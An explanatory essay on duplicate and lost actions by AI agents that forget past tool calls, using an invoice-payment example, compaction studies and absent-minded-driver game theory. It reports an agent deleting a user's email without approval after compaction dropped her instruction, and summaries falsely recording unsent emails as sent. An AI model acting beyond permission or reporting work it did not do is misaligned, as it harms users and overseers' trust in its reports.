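# Duplicate and lost actions by AI agents that cannot recall whether they already acted

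## What it means for an agent not to know whether it has acted

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. Agents send email, move money and delete files through other people's software, over networks and on machines that sometimes fail. An agent may therefore be unable to tell whether it has already done what its user asked for, and so risks either repeating the action or never doing it. Engineers of distributed systems (programs on separate machines that cooperate by exchanging messages) have dealt with this problem for decades. Agents complicate it because the model making the decision relies on a text record of the past, which other software can shorten or lose.

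Suppose an agent must pay a 900-euro invoice, number 4471, once and email the supplier once to confirm the payment.

### The loop and what the model can recall

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program called the *harness* assembles a text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a *tool call*, a request to outside software, such as "pay 900 euros to this account". The harness passes the tool call on, appends the tool's output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

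An undisturbed run for invoice 4471 takes three queries. On the first, the model requests the payment, and the bank returns an *acknowledgement*, a reply confirming that it carried out the action. The second query's input includes the acknowledgement, and the model requests the email. On the third, the model reports that the job is done.

The text that the model receives at each step is its *context*, and the context is all it can recall of the task. In Codex, the harness sends the whole history with every request, and Bolin explains that OpenAI keeps the requests stateless on purpose. The model that requests the email "remembers" paying only in the sense that its input contains a line about the payment. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach the context's maximum length. Harnesses then use *compaction*, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary, and the agent continues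 from that.

Once the payment of 900 euros has left the account, the money stays gone whatever happens to the text. Programmers call such a change in the outside world a *side effect*, even when, as here, it is the purpose of the call.

### Three ways to lose track of invoice 4471

Suppose an agent handles many invoices in a day, and the bank acknowledges its payment of invoice 4471. Before the agent sends the email, its context fills up and the harness compacts it. The summary keeps the task, the invoice number and the amount, but omits the bank's acknowledgement. The model sees an open invoice and pays it again. Just as easily, a summary containing the words "4471 handled" can lead the agent to skip an email it never sent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, says that shortening a context requires irreversible decisions about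 what to keep, and that it is hard to know which parts later steps will need. Starting a new session removes even more. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company's engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

A harness crash can also leave an agent not knowing whether it has made the payment, even if nothing was removed from its context beforehand. The model requests the payment, the harness logs the request and sends it to the bank, the bank pays and sends back an acknowledgement, and the harness logs that too. A crash can happen between any two of these steps, and what the restarted agent finds depends on which steps left a lasting record. In the first version of Anthropic's service, the log was in the same container (a sealed-off environment for running software) as the harness, so if the container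 failed, the log was lost too. The engineers later moved the log outside the container, so a new harness can now fetch it and resume from the last event. This helps, but the last event may be the payment request, with no reply after it. And if a harness sends the request before logging it, a crash in between can leave the log with no record of a payment the bank has made.

In the last version, the harness sends the payment request, waits thirty seconds, receives no reply and appends the word "timeout" to the context. Nothing has been cut from the context and nothing has crashed, so the model has a complete record of what it did, including the amount and the account number, but it has no information about what the bank did.

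### Forgotten attempts and unknown results

After the compaction, the agent has forgotten that it tried to pay, whereas after the timeout it remembers trying but does not know the result. A crash can leave it in either position, depending on whether the attempt was recorded in the log. Forgotten attempts and unknown results are worth distinguishing because they look different to the agent and need different fixes.

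When an agent has forgotten its payment, nothing in its context suggests that it may have already paid. The invoice looks unpaid, so the agent sensibly pays it, as confidently as it did the first time. Game theorists speak of *imperfect recall* when a decision maker forgets something it once knew or did, and of *absentmindedness* when it cannot tell a first visit to a decision from a later one. An agent facing a timeout, however, knows that the payment is in doubt and can respond, for instance with a *read-back*, a query made after an uncertain action to see whether the effect exists. Here, it would search the bank's list of payments for one that matches invoice 4471.

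Better memory is enough to deal with forgetting. An *action ledger* is a lasting record, stored outside the context, of the actions an agent has intended, sent and confirmed. It would have kept the line that the compaction dropped. But the agent could not tell from even a complete memory whether the payment that timed out had gone through, because the bank's answer never reached it. Both problems can also occur together, as when a payment times out and a later compaction removes the record of the timeout.

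Email had the problem of unknown results long before AI agents did. In *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, Partridge (1988) tried to explain why users of CSNET, an early computer network, kept receiving the same message several times. Under the mail protocol SMTP, the sending machine ends a message with a line containing a single dot and then waits for a confirming reply. If the connection breaks after the receiver accepts the message but before the reply arrives, the sender has no confirmation that the message was accepted. It has to treat the delivery as failed and send the message again.

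The interval often lasted minutes, because receiving machines did things like expanding an entire mailing list before they replied. Partridge suspected that it was the second leading cause of duplicate mail on the Internet, after mail loops. He advised receivers to reply sooner and senders to wait at least five minutes, which shortens the interval but does not eliminate it. *Re: Processing after the end of DATA* (2010), a message on a mailing list about SMTP, quotes a later version of the mail standard that still requires receivers to keep the response time short so that timeouts don't cause duplicates. These duplicates occur even though the sending machine has a perfect record of what it sent.

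### What a timeout can hide

A write request that times out may still have succeeded. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of duplicate side effects in agents, lists five states that a write request can be in without the agent knowing which. The table applies them to invoice 4471, on the assumption that the bank treats every request as new.

| Hidden state of the payment request | If the agent pays again | If the agent stops |
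|---|---|---|
| Never executed | Paid once | Never paid |
| Executed, reply lost | Paid twice | Paid once |
| Still in flight | Paid twice, as soon as the original request lands | Paid once, a little later |
| Partly executed (a batch of invoices, of which the bank paid 4471 and then broke off) | 4471 paid twice, the rest of the batch once | 4471 paid once, the rest of the batch never |
| Executed twice | Paid three times | Paid twice |

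"It failed" describes only the top row. A request still in flight leads to a *late commit*, an action that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting for it. The bottom row results from *redelivery*, when the network or a queue delivers the same request to the receiver twice. Redelivery can go unnoticed even without a timeout. In the simulated services that Li built for the study, an agent whose request arrived twice gets an ordinary success message.

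A timeout reads the same whether the bank never saw the request, paid but the reply was lost, or is about to pay, so the agent cannot tell from the wording which happened. A general server error (HTTP code 500) is just as ambiguous, because a server can make the payment and then break down before it confirms. Li concludes that an agent cannot base its choice on the hidden state. It can gather evidence by reading, waiting or asking a person, or it can pick an action that is safe in every state the evidence leaves open. In Li's services, however, a refusal because of too many requests or a misnamed field always means that nothing happened, and the agent can correct the request or try later.

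Evidence can also mislead an agent, because finding no record of an action does not establish that it didn't happen or won't still happen. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of single decisions after a timeout, includes a situation in which an agent has looked for its action using a lookup with weak guarantees and found nothing. The request may have ended without any effect, it may still be running and take effect later, or it may have taken effect but not yet appear in the lookup. Repeating the action without protection against duplicates produces a duplicate in the last two possibilities, while stopping leaves the work undone in the first. The test weights the three possibilities equally by design, so this does not mean there is a two-in-three chance of paying a real invoice twice.

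### Duplicate actions and lost actions

A *duplicate action* is a side effect that happens more often than intended, even if someone later undoes it. Li keeps two counts for every required effect: how many times it occurred over the whole run, and how many instances still stand at the end. If the agent pays invoice 4471 twice and then obtains a refund, the first count is two and the second is one. The second payment is still a duplicate because the money left the account again. The refund is a *compensation*, a later action meant to repair an earlier one without erasing that it happened. For the same reason, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) warn in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that task success can obscure such failures, because an agent may reach the correct outcome by an unsafe path.

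A *lost action* is an intended side effect that never happens, because the agent wrongly believes it happened or avoids repeating it in case it did. Lost actions deserve as much attention as duplicates. Liu and colleagues point out that a test which counts only duplicates rewards a model for always leaving the matter unresolved, even when it could safely repeat the action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeating the whole workflow can duplicate irreversible effects, while stopping can leave legitimate obligations unmet.

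Whether a duplicate or a lost action is worse depends on the action. A second payment of 900 euros is expensive, but a bank or an honest supplier can return the money. A lost payment brings a reminder and perhaps a late fee, and the agent can still pay. A second copy of the email would only puzzle the supplier for a moment, but no one can take it back. As Zhu and colleagues note, deleting a record does not retract a message that has already arrived. In this example the duplicate payment does more harm than the duplicate email, even though only the payment can be reversed, so whether an action can be undone is a poor guide to how bad it would be to do it twice. A duplicate email could do more harm if it also asked the supplier to ship the next order, because the supplier might send two shipments.

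Whether repeating a file deletion does harm can depend on how the agent identifies the file. Suppose the agent must delete the draft "invoice-4471-draft.pdf" after paying. If it deletes the file by name, forgets, and does so again, the second call does nothing, unless someone has since saved a new file under that name. If its instruction is to delete the oldest file in the folder, the second call removes a different file, possibly one that the company needs. If the deletion never happens, the only result is a stale draft left in the folder.

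Engineers call an operation *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a named file is idempotent, but deleting the oldest file is not, because each repeat deletes a different file. MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, contrasts deleting an item by its identifier with adding a row to a table, where every repeat adds another row. Repeating an idempotent operation can still produce a different reply. The first deletion typically returns a success code and the next returns "not found", which an agent that has forgotten the first deletion could easily mistake for a failure. Repeating a plain payment request makes another payment, unless the bank accepts an *idempotency key*, a label sent with a request so that the receiver carries out only one request with that label.

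### What a system can promise

The remaining basic terms describe promises about how many times something happens. Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014), a manual for calling procedures on other machines, uses them to describe what a caller may assume about the number of times a procedure ran. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* applies them to messages between programs.

- *At-most-once*: the action never happens twice, but it may not happen at all.
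- *At-least-once*: the action never goes missing, but it may happen more than once.
- *Exactly-once effect*: the world changes once, however many requests the agent sent.

An agent that never repeats a payment request after a timeout follows an at-most-once policy, and invoice 4471 may stay unpaid. An agent that repeats the request until the bank acknowledges it follows an at-least-once policy, and the supplier may receive 1,800 euros or more. The user wants the exactly-once effect, which means that the invoice is paid once, however many requests the agent sends. An agent cannot always secure this on its own. Even if it sends only one request, the network may deliver that request twice and cause two payments.

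## How an agent loses the record of its own actions

An agent forgets that it paid an invoice when other software shortens or replaces its context. Developers set this up deliberately, often well before the context is full, because models use a long text less accurately even when all the relevant information is still in it (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Slipstream*, cites advice from Anthropic to compact, or shorten, the context for some workloads at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent that handles invoices all day could go through many compactions.

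Suppose the agent has just paid invoice 4471 and has not yet emailed the supplier. Its context contains:

1. the user's task, which is to pay invoice 4471 once and email the supplier once
2. the agent's request to pay 900 euros
3. the bank's acknowledgement, with a payment reference
4. the agent's remark that it will email the supplier next

What the agent does now depends on which of these items survive, and in what form.

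### Compaction

Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page of developer documentation, describes how the company's model, Claude, summarizes long conversations. When the input passes a token threshold, Claude writes a summary of the conversation, and Anthropic's interface puts it in a special block. On later requests, the interface drops every message before that block, so the model sees only what the summary preserves of them.

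Developers can also choose when to compact. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a program can request a summary on demand and replace the summarized messages with it. A developer could therefore avoid compacting between the payment and the email, but after a later compaction the agent would still rely on the summary to know that it had done both.

Some harnesses keep the user's original message word for word and summarize only what came after it. This preserves the task, but it makes the agent more likely to pay twice, because the instruction to pay invoice 4471 stays in full while the summary may omit the payment.

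The opposite error occurs when the summary turns the agent's remark "will email the supplier next" into "supplier emailed". The agent then has a record of an email that never went out, so it reports success and stops. No error message appears, and the supplier doesn't hear from the company.

The instructions for writing the summary can make either error more likely. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) reprint the prompt that the open-source agent OpenClaw uses to write summaries. It requires five headings, none specifically for completed actions: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers. The prompt asks for completed requests to be put somewhere other than the pending list but doesn't specify where.

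It also requires the user's latest unresolved request to come first in the pending list. After the payment, the agent still has to email the supplier, so the list begins with the whole request, "pay invoice 4471 and email the supplier". The agent will know about the payment only if the summary mentions it under another heading. OpenClaw then checks that the summary contains the headings, the identifiers and the pending request, but not that it covers the actions already taken. It copies up to twelve missing identifiers from the last ten messages it summarized, so the bank's payment reference might survive, but only as a number with no explanation. The agent would have to guess from it that a payment took place.

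A developer can read OpenClaw's summary, but OpenAI's documentation describes a compaction item that is encrypted and not meant for people to interpret. To find out whether that item still records the payment, a developer would have to ask the agent or watch what it does next.

### Clearing old tool results

Another method removes only the output of old tool calls and leaves the rest of the conversation in place. Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends it for agents that use tools heavily and no longer need the old results. LangChain, a software library for building agents, offers the same method. By default, it starts clearing at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results, according to LangChain's *ClearToolUsesEdit*. The example settings in LangChain's *Class ClearToolUsesEdit*, which documents the JavaScript version, replace each older result with "[cleared]".

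After paying, the agent might look up the supplier's address, open an email template and read the next invoice. Those three results push out the bank's acknowledgement. At its next step, the agent still sees its request to pay 900 euros, followed by "[cleared]". It remembers trying to pay but doesn't know whether the payment went through, just as after a timeout, even though the bank answered.

This is still better than a summary that omits the payment, because the agent can see that something is missing and check with the bank. The protection is weaker if a developer also clears the inputs of old calls, because the agent can then see that it once used the payment tool, but not for which invoice or amount.

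LangChain's settings also let the developer exempt particular tools from clearing. Exempting the payment and email tools would take up little context, since an acknowledgement is short compared with a web page or a long document. But the exemption applies only to this kind of clearing, so a later compaction could still drop the acknowledgement.

### New sessions and handovers

An agent that works across several sessions depends on notes, such as a text file that it reads at the start of each session. The timing of these notes matters as much as their content. Suppose the agent updates its file after every ten invoices, and a session ends just after it pays invoice 4471, the seventh in a batch. The file was accurate when the agent last updated it, but it still lists invoice 4471 as unpaid, so the agent pays it again in the next session.

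In a handover, one instance of a model writes the notes and another continues from them. The new instance never saw the bank's acknowledgement, so it cannot check whether "4471 done" refers to the payment, the email or both. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the writer matters by keeping the same model working on programming tasks and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. The share of tasks solved ranged from 49.0% with the worst summarizer to 55.5% with the best. They measured only task success, so the result doesn't show how many of the failures came from forgotten actions.

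A new instance can also learn from what its predecessor changed in the outside world. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) restarted a programming agent partway through its tasks with neither the earlier conversation nor a summary. When restarted three quarters of the way through, the agent solved 71.9% of the tasks if it had the partly edited files, but 15.6% if it had to start from the original files. The edited files preserved much of the progress that the agent could not recall.

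The same study found that compacting later hurt web research but helped programming. Success in web research fell from 52.9% after an early compaction to 34.6% after a late one, while in programming it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A research agent keeps most of its findings in its context, while a programming agent leaves much of its work in files.

An invoice agent also has evidence outside its context, in the bank's list of payments and the folder of sent mail. But it can make a second payment without opening the list of payments, so it has to decide to check. A programming agent, by contrast, comes across its earlier edits when it opens the files it needs to work on.

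### Plans that turn into memories

Many summaries contain plans as well as events. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems and found that 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. The model writing the summary therefore also works out what the agent should do next. The agent later reads those conclusions next to the facts and cannot tell which came from a tool and which from the summarizer.

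Researchers analysed 667 summaries generated with OpenClaw's prompt on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. A separate model judged whether each entry had a source, either in a tool's output or in the previous summary. Only 3.4% of the exact identifiers lacked a source, compared with 67.7% of the open to-dos. These shares are upper bounds, because the judge tended to miss sources. In a separate check, 90.6% of the entries without a source were correct, about the same as the 92.2% among entries with one.

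New unsupported entries also keep appearing. Each summary contained around four decisions or to-dos that lacked a source, and only about a fifth of these were still there in the next summary. So even if one summary correctly lists the supplier's email as outstanding, the next one may not.

Some of these entries led to wrong actions. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a particular entry in the summary. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary listed sending the friend "the comma-separated movie list" as a to-do, and the agent sent every title in the user's note.

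I would be misleading to read this as 29 cases of false memory.

Fifteen of the 29 entries restated the user's task with a different meaning, and five invented something for the agent to deliver. Three contradicted a tool's output, and the other six either carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete. A false entry such as "supplier emailed" could only belong to the last two groups, which total nine entries. The evidence is also weaker than the totals suggest, because language models did the tracing and nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task.

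Min and Chen address this by deleting entries without a source before the agent sees the summary. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, this raised the share of AppWorld tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts from 64.3% to 73.2%. For invoice 4471, the filter could remove a false "supplier emailed" because no tool output showed that the email was sent. It could not restore a missing "paid", since it only deletes. If the false entry got past the filter once, the previous summary would be its source at the next compaction.

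In Hermes, another open-source agent, each summary carries a notice to treat it as background and not as instructions. That may discourage the agent from carrying out an invented task, but it doesn't address a false report that the email has been sent, because such a report isn't an instruction.

### Repeated work after compaction

None of the compaction studies discussed here counts duplicate side effects, such as second payments, but some measure the closely related question of whether agents recognize what they have finished.

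*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would end the task when it should, at the final decision of AppWorld runs that had gone through compaction. The model chose its next action ten times from each of several versions of the context. It ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history, but in only 44.6% with a summary and a limit of about 2,000 tokens. At the same limit, dropping the oldest messages and keeping the recent ones unchanged gave 77.2%.

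An agent that has paid invoice 4471 and emailed the supplier should stop. If it continues, it might only check the bank's list again, or it might send a second email. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, but it suggests that agents are better at recognizing that a task is finished when they see the recent messages than when they see a summary of them.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Min and colleagues compared the model's actions when it had its full history with its actions when it had shortened versions, on a scale where 0 means the same choices and 1 means no overlap. The difference was 0.149 when the latest messages were kept word for word, 0.233 when they were summarized, and 0.289 when they were missing. So even if a summary mentions the payment, that mention may influence the agent less than the bank's acknowledgement would have. The researchers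 could not fully distinguish information that the summary had lost from information that the agent failed to use.

They also let agents continue for up to five actions from 590 compaction points, with and without the new summary. With the summary, agents took more actions that the simulated apps rejected and repeated more tool calls. But a call counted as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one, so a harmless second lookup of the same contact would count, while a second payment with a different description might not.

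Min and colleagues then used the rejected and repeated actions to improve the summarizer's prompt. Average success on a separate set of AppWorld tasks rose from 71.4% with OpenClaw's prompt to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% when the agent had its full history.

CompAct-Bench tests whether an agent can still finish a task after its history is compacted. Its 200 tasks cover web research, programming and office work, and the agent had solved each of them in three out of three attempts without compaction. The researchers stopped a successful run partway through, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from there with only as many further actions as the original run had needed. The success rate averaged 56.7% across twelve summarizing models and reached 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5.

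Of the failed continuations, 54.8% repeated work the agent had already completed, while 9.8% skipped unfinished work or claimed to have done it. This suggests that an invoice agent would be more likely to pay twice than to forget to pay. Repetition was 18.2 percentage points more common when the summary had left out an important fact.

There are several reasons to be careful with that inference. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked only some of them by hand. The percentages cover only failed runs, and an agent can fail because repeated steps use up its limited number of actions. An agent allowed more actions might repeat a step and still finish the task, so these figures would not include it. Most importantly, repeating a 900-euro payment does more harm than repeating a web search, which only wastes time.

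Slipstream is designed to catch bad summaries before an agent depends on them. The agent keeps working from its full context while a model writes the summary. In tests, the agent completed an average of two to four more steps in that time. A judge model then compares the summary with those steps. If the agent relied on a fact that the summary lacks, or followed a plan that the summary contradicts, the system corrects the summary before the agent switches to it. The steps taken in the meantime stay in the context, so the record of an email sent during the check is not lost.

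This method raised success by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction on programming and web research. Running the two processes in parallel without the judge saved time but improved success little or not at all, so the gain seems to come from the judge's check. The researchers attribute about 90% of the compaction failures they saw to omissions, the kind of error that would drop the record of a payment.

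However, the check can only protect facts that the agent will soon use. The judge can detect that the summary omits a payment if the agent's next step is to email the supplier about it. Once the agent has sent that email and moved on to invoice 4472, its next few steps don't depend on 4471, so nothing reveals the omission to the judge. Most errors in the programming and research tasks showed up within three steps, but a forgotten payment might not show up until a reminder arrives days later. The study measured task success and speed, so it provides no direct evidence on whether the check misses such payments.

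### When compaction removes an instruction

Compaction can also remove something the user said. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, after compaction dropped her instruction to wait for approval. The agent had lost that instruction rather than the memory of an earlier deletion.

If the same thing happened to an invoice agent whose user wanted to approve every payment, the agent might pay invoice 4471 exactly once, but without permission. An action ledger would record that payment correctly but would not prevent it.

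## Acting without memory as a decision problem

An agent may pay invoice 4471, lose the record of the payment from its context, and then have to decide again whether to pay it. Game theorists have studied such decisions since the 1950s. Their models show how well an agent can do when it cannot recall its own actions, and how much it would gain from remembering a single fact.

### What the agent can tell apart

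Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. At each branching point, or node, either the agent chooses an action or chance determines what happens, such as whether the network loses a reply. The path from the start of the tree to a node is that node's history. An *information set* is a group of the agent's nodes that it cannot tell apart. The agent knows which information set it is in but not which node, so it must follow the same rule at all of them. For a language model, two situations belong to the same information set if the harness would send the model the same text in both.

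*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) traces the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall to Kuhn (1953). It defines the distinction in terms of the agent's experience, which is the sequence of information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it has taken. An agent has *perfect recall* if all histories in the same information set contain the same experience. Such an agent may not know what the network did, but it can always reconstruct what it saw and did itself.

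An agent whose request times out can have perfect recall and still not know whether the bank paid or the request never arrived, because it observes the same thing in both cases. This is a case of *imperfect information*, since the agent never knew which one happened.

If the agent takes a step with the bank's reply in view and the harness later replaces the reply with "[cleared]", the agent has imperfect recall. It saw an acknowledgement in one possible history and a refusal in another, and it has forgotten which reply it observed. An agent can also forget its own action. If it had to approve or reject the invoice and the summary contains only "4471 reviewed", it knows that it made a decision but not which one.

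After a compaction that removes every trace of the payment, "not yet paid" and "paid, then wiped" can be in the same information set, even though one history is a continuation of the other. Piccione and Rubinstein named this absentmindedness. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from ordinary forgetfulness with two versions of a coin game. In the forgetful version, Bob submits a move in advance and has to confirm it on the day of the game, but cannot remember what he submitted. In the absentminded version, a coin starts heads up and Bob decides whether to turn it over. When he sees heads, he cannot remember whether he has already decided to leave it that way, so he decides again. An agent looking at an invoice that still seems unpaid is in this second position.

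Real contexts are rarely identical before and after a wipe. The date may have changed, or the session may have a new number, but such a clue helps only if the model draws the right conclusion from it. Piccione and Rubinstein also count someone as having imperfect recall if they have the evidence but cannot make the inference. They exclude external memory aids, which would include an action ledger, so their analysis applies to an agent without such aids.

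In an older interpretation, due to Isbell, the decision maker is an organization whose members share the same goal, act at different times and cannot pass on everything they know. This fits a language model agent well, with each query to the model as a separate member.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a man in a bar who is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

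If he follows a fixed rule, he does the same thing at both exits, so he can never get home. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue.

When he reaches an exit, the plan looks wrong. Since he plans to pass both exits, he thinks it equally likely that he is at either one. Exiting would then give him an even chance of getting home, which is worth 2 on average, more than the motel. But if he would exit for this reason now, he would have done so at the first exit too. He must therefore be at the first exit, where he should continue. He has learned nothing on the way, because he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

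The driver can do better by randomizing. If he exits with probability x each time, his average payoff is 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)². The first term is 4 times the chance that he passes the first exit and takes the second, and the second term is the chance that he passes both and ends up at the motel. A coin toss gives 1.25, and the best choice, x = 1/3, gives 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, for a single decision maker, only absentmindedness can make randomizing strictly better than every fixed rule. Randomizing helps the driver because he needs to pass the first exit and take the second, and a fixed rule makes him do the same thing at both since he cannot tell them apart.

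Randomizing does not remove the conflict. A driver who exits with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so on reaching an exit he should assign probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he believes he can now choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, he will want to exit with probability 2/3 instead. The only probability he would not want to revise is 5/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

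Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but that there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. He has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given, though he knows the same reasoning applies there, and he can coordinate the two only in the bar. If he will exit with probability 1/3 at the other exit, exiting now gives 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing gives 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, where 2 is his expected payoff after passing the first exit. The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

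*Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion by a somewhat different argument. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept as plausible that a driver would take changing his mind now as no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances, but they see no reason to treat this as the only possible assumption.

The dispute is mostly about how the driver should reason once on the road. In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the plan made in the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior". An agent's designer is in the same position as the driver in the bar, because the designer can choose a rule before the agent has forgotten anything.

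### An agent that may already have paid

For invoice 4471, the aim is to make exactly one payment. The following model keeps everything else as simple as possible.

1. The harness starts the agent with the open invoice in its context, and the agent pays with probability p.
2. With probability q, whether or not the agent paid, the harness wipes the context and starts the agent once more with exactly the same text. The agent again pays with probability p.
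3. Every payment takes effect. The run succeeds only if the supplier receives exactly one payment.

Each start is a *waking*. The agent wakes only once with probability 1 − q, and then succeeds with probability p. It wakes twice with probability q, and then succeeds if it pays at one waking but not the other, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The overall chance of success is

(1 − q)p + 2qp(1 − p) = p(1 + q) − 2qp².

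An agent that always pays has p = 1 and succeeds with probability 1 − q. If it becomes slightly less likely to pay, its chance of success falls by the same small amount when it wakes once, but rises by about twice that amount when it wakes twice. Lowering p from 1 therefore helps only if 2q exceeds 1 − q, which means q is above 1/3. For smaller q, the agent should always pay, as it would if it knew it had not yet paid.

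Above 1/3, the formula reaches its maximum at p = (1 + q)/(4q), where the chance of success is (1 + q)²/(8q).

| Chance of a wipe (q) | Success if the agent always pays | Best p | Success at the best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When q = 1/2, an agent that always pays makes a duplicate payment in half of all runs and never misses a payment. An agent that pays with probability p = 0.75 pays twice in about 28% of runs and not at all in about 16%, so randomizing prevents some duplicates but causes some lost payments. The two errors have equal weight in the model. If one were worse than the other, the best p would change.

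The more times the agent is woken, the less likely it is to pay exactly once. If the harness always wakes the agent n times, the best choice is to pay with probability 1/n each time. The chance of exactly one payment is then (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 50% for two wakings and 39% for ten, and approaches 37% as n grows.

No company would accept an agent that pays its invoices correctly 56% of the time. But the calculation gives the best result an agent can achieve without memory, which is a useful baseline for measuring how much a little memory would help.

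### What a restart counter is worth

Suppose the harness adds a line to the context that reads "start 1" or "start 2". The agent can then pay at the first waking and not at the second, so it always succeeds, whatever the value of q. When q = 1/2, this single bit of memory raises the chance of success from 56.25% to 100%.

The counter does not record the payment, so at the second start the agent still cannot recall whether it paid. It can infer that it did, because its rule is to always pay at start 1. The counter has removed the absentmindedness, and the fixed rule makes up for the missing memory. The harness has to store the new count before it lets the agent act. If it waits until the end of the run, a crash can leave the counter at 1, and the restarted agent will pay again.

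The inference also fails if the first run can crash before it pays. Suppose q = 1/2, every restart follows a crash, and in a fraction s of those crashes the agent had chosen to pay but the request had not yet left the harness. The agent then sees "start 2" whether or not the bank has paid. An agent that holds back at start 2 succeeds with probability 1 − s/2, while one that pays again succeeds with probability (1 + s)/2. If s = 1/5, holding back succeeds 90% of the time and paying again 60%. If s = 1/2, both succeed 75% of the time.

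Tossing a coin would not improve on the better of the two options. The agent can work out its own choice from its rule, but it does not know what the crash prevented, so it now has a problem of imperfect information. It needs evidence about the payment itself, which a count of restarts cannot provide.

A label can help even if it doesn't reveal the order of the wakings. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argues that theorists should never put two decisions on the same path into one information set. His version of the driver's problem has two separate agents, either of whom may come first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this changes the problem, because one agent could always exit while the other always continues. That would give an average payoff of 2, which the original driver cannot achieve.

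For invoice 4471, the difference they object to would help. Suppose the harness labels the first waking A or B at random and gives any second waking the other label, and the agent pays only when it sees A. The agent succeeds if A comes first, or if B comes first and there is a second waking. With q = 1/2, it has a 75% chance of success, compared with 56.25% under the best rule without labels.

### How likely is it that the agent has already acted?

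Without a counter or labels, an agent that sees the open invoice might ask how likely it is that this is its second waking. People who agree on the model still give two main answers.

One way to estimate the probability that the current waking is the second is to count wakings over many runs. If q = 1/2, a hundred runs contain a hundred first wakings and about fifty second ones, so about a third of all wakings are second wakings. In general, the long-run share is q/(1 + q), and Piccione and Rubinstein adopt it as the agent's belief.

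Under the other answer, each history keeps the probability it had before the run began. In the example, half of the runs have two wakings, and the agent divides the probability of those runs equally between the two wakings. The probability that this is the second waking is then q/2, or one quarter. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider this rule reasonable.

Neither number is the probability that the agent has already paid, because it may not have paid the first time. With p = 0.75, that probability is 1/4 if the agent counts wakings and 3/16 if it weights histories.

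*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), connects these rules to "thirding" and "halving", two positions on the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember an earlier waking. Thirders give the outcome with one waking a probability of 1/3, and halvers give it 1/2. An agent in the wipe model with q = 1/2 would likewise give a probability of 1/3 or 1/2 to waking only once.

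#### Counting wakings

If the agent counts wakings and treats its behaviour at the other waking as fixed, it has no reason to depart from the best plan. Take q = 1/2 and p = 0.75:

- At a first waking, which has probability 2/3, paying succeeds with probability 5/8, because it fails only if there is a second waking and the agent pays then too. Holding back succeeds with probability 3/8.
- At a second waking, which has probability 1/3, paying succeeds with probability 1/4, the chance that the agent held back before. Holding back succeeds with probability 3/4.

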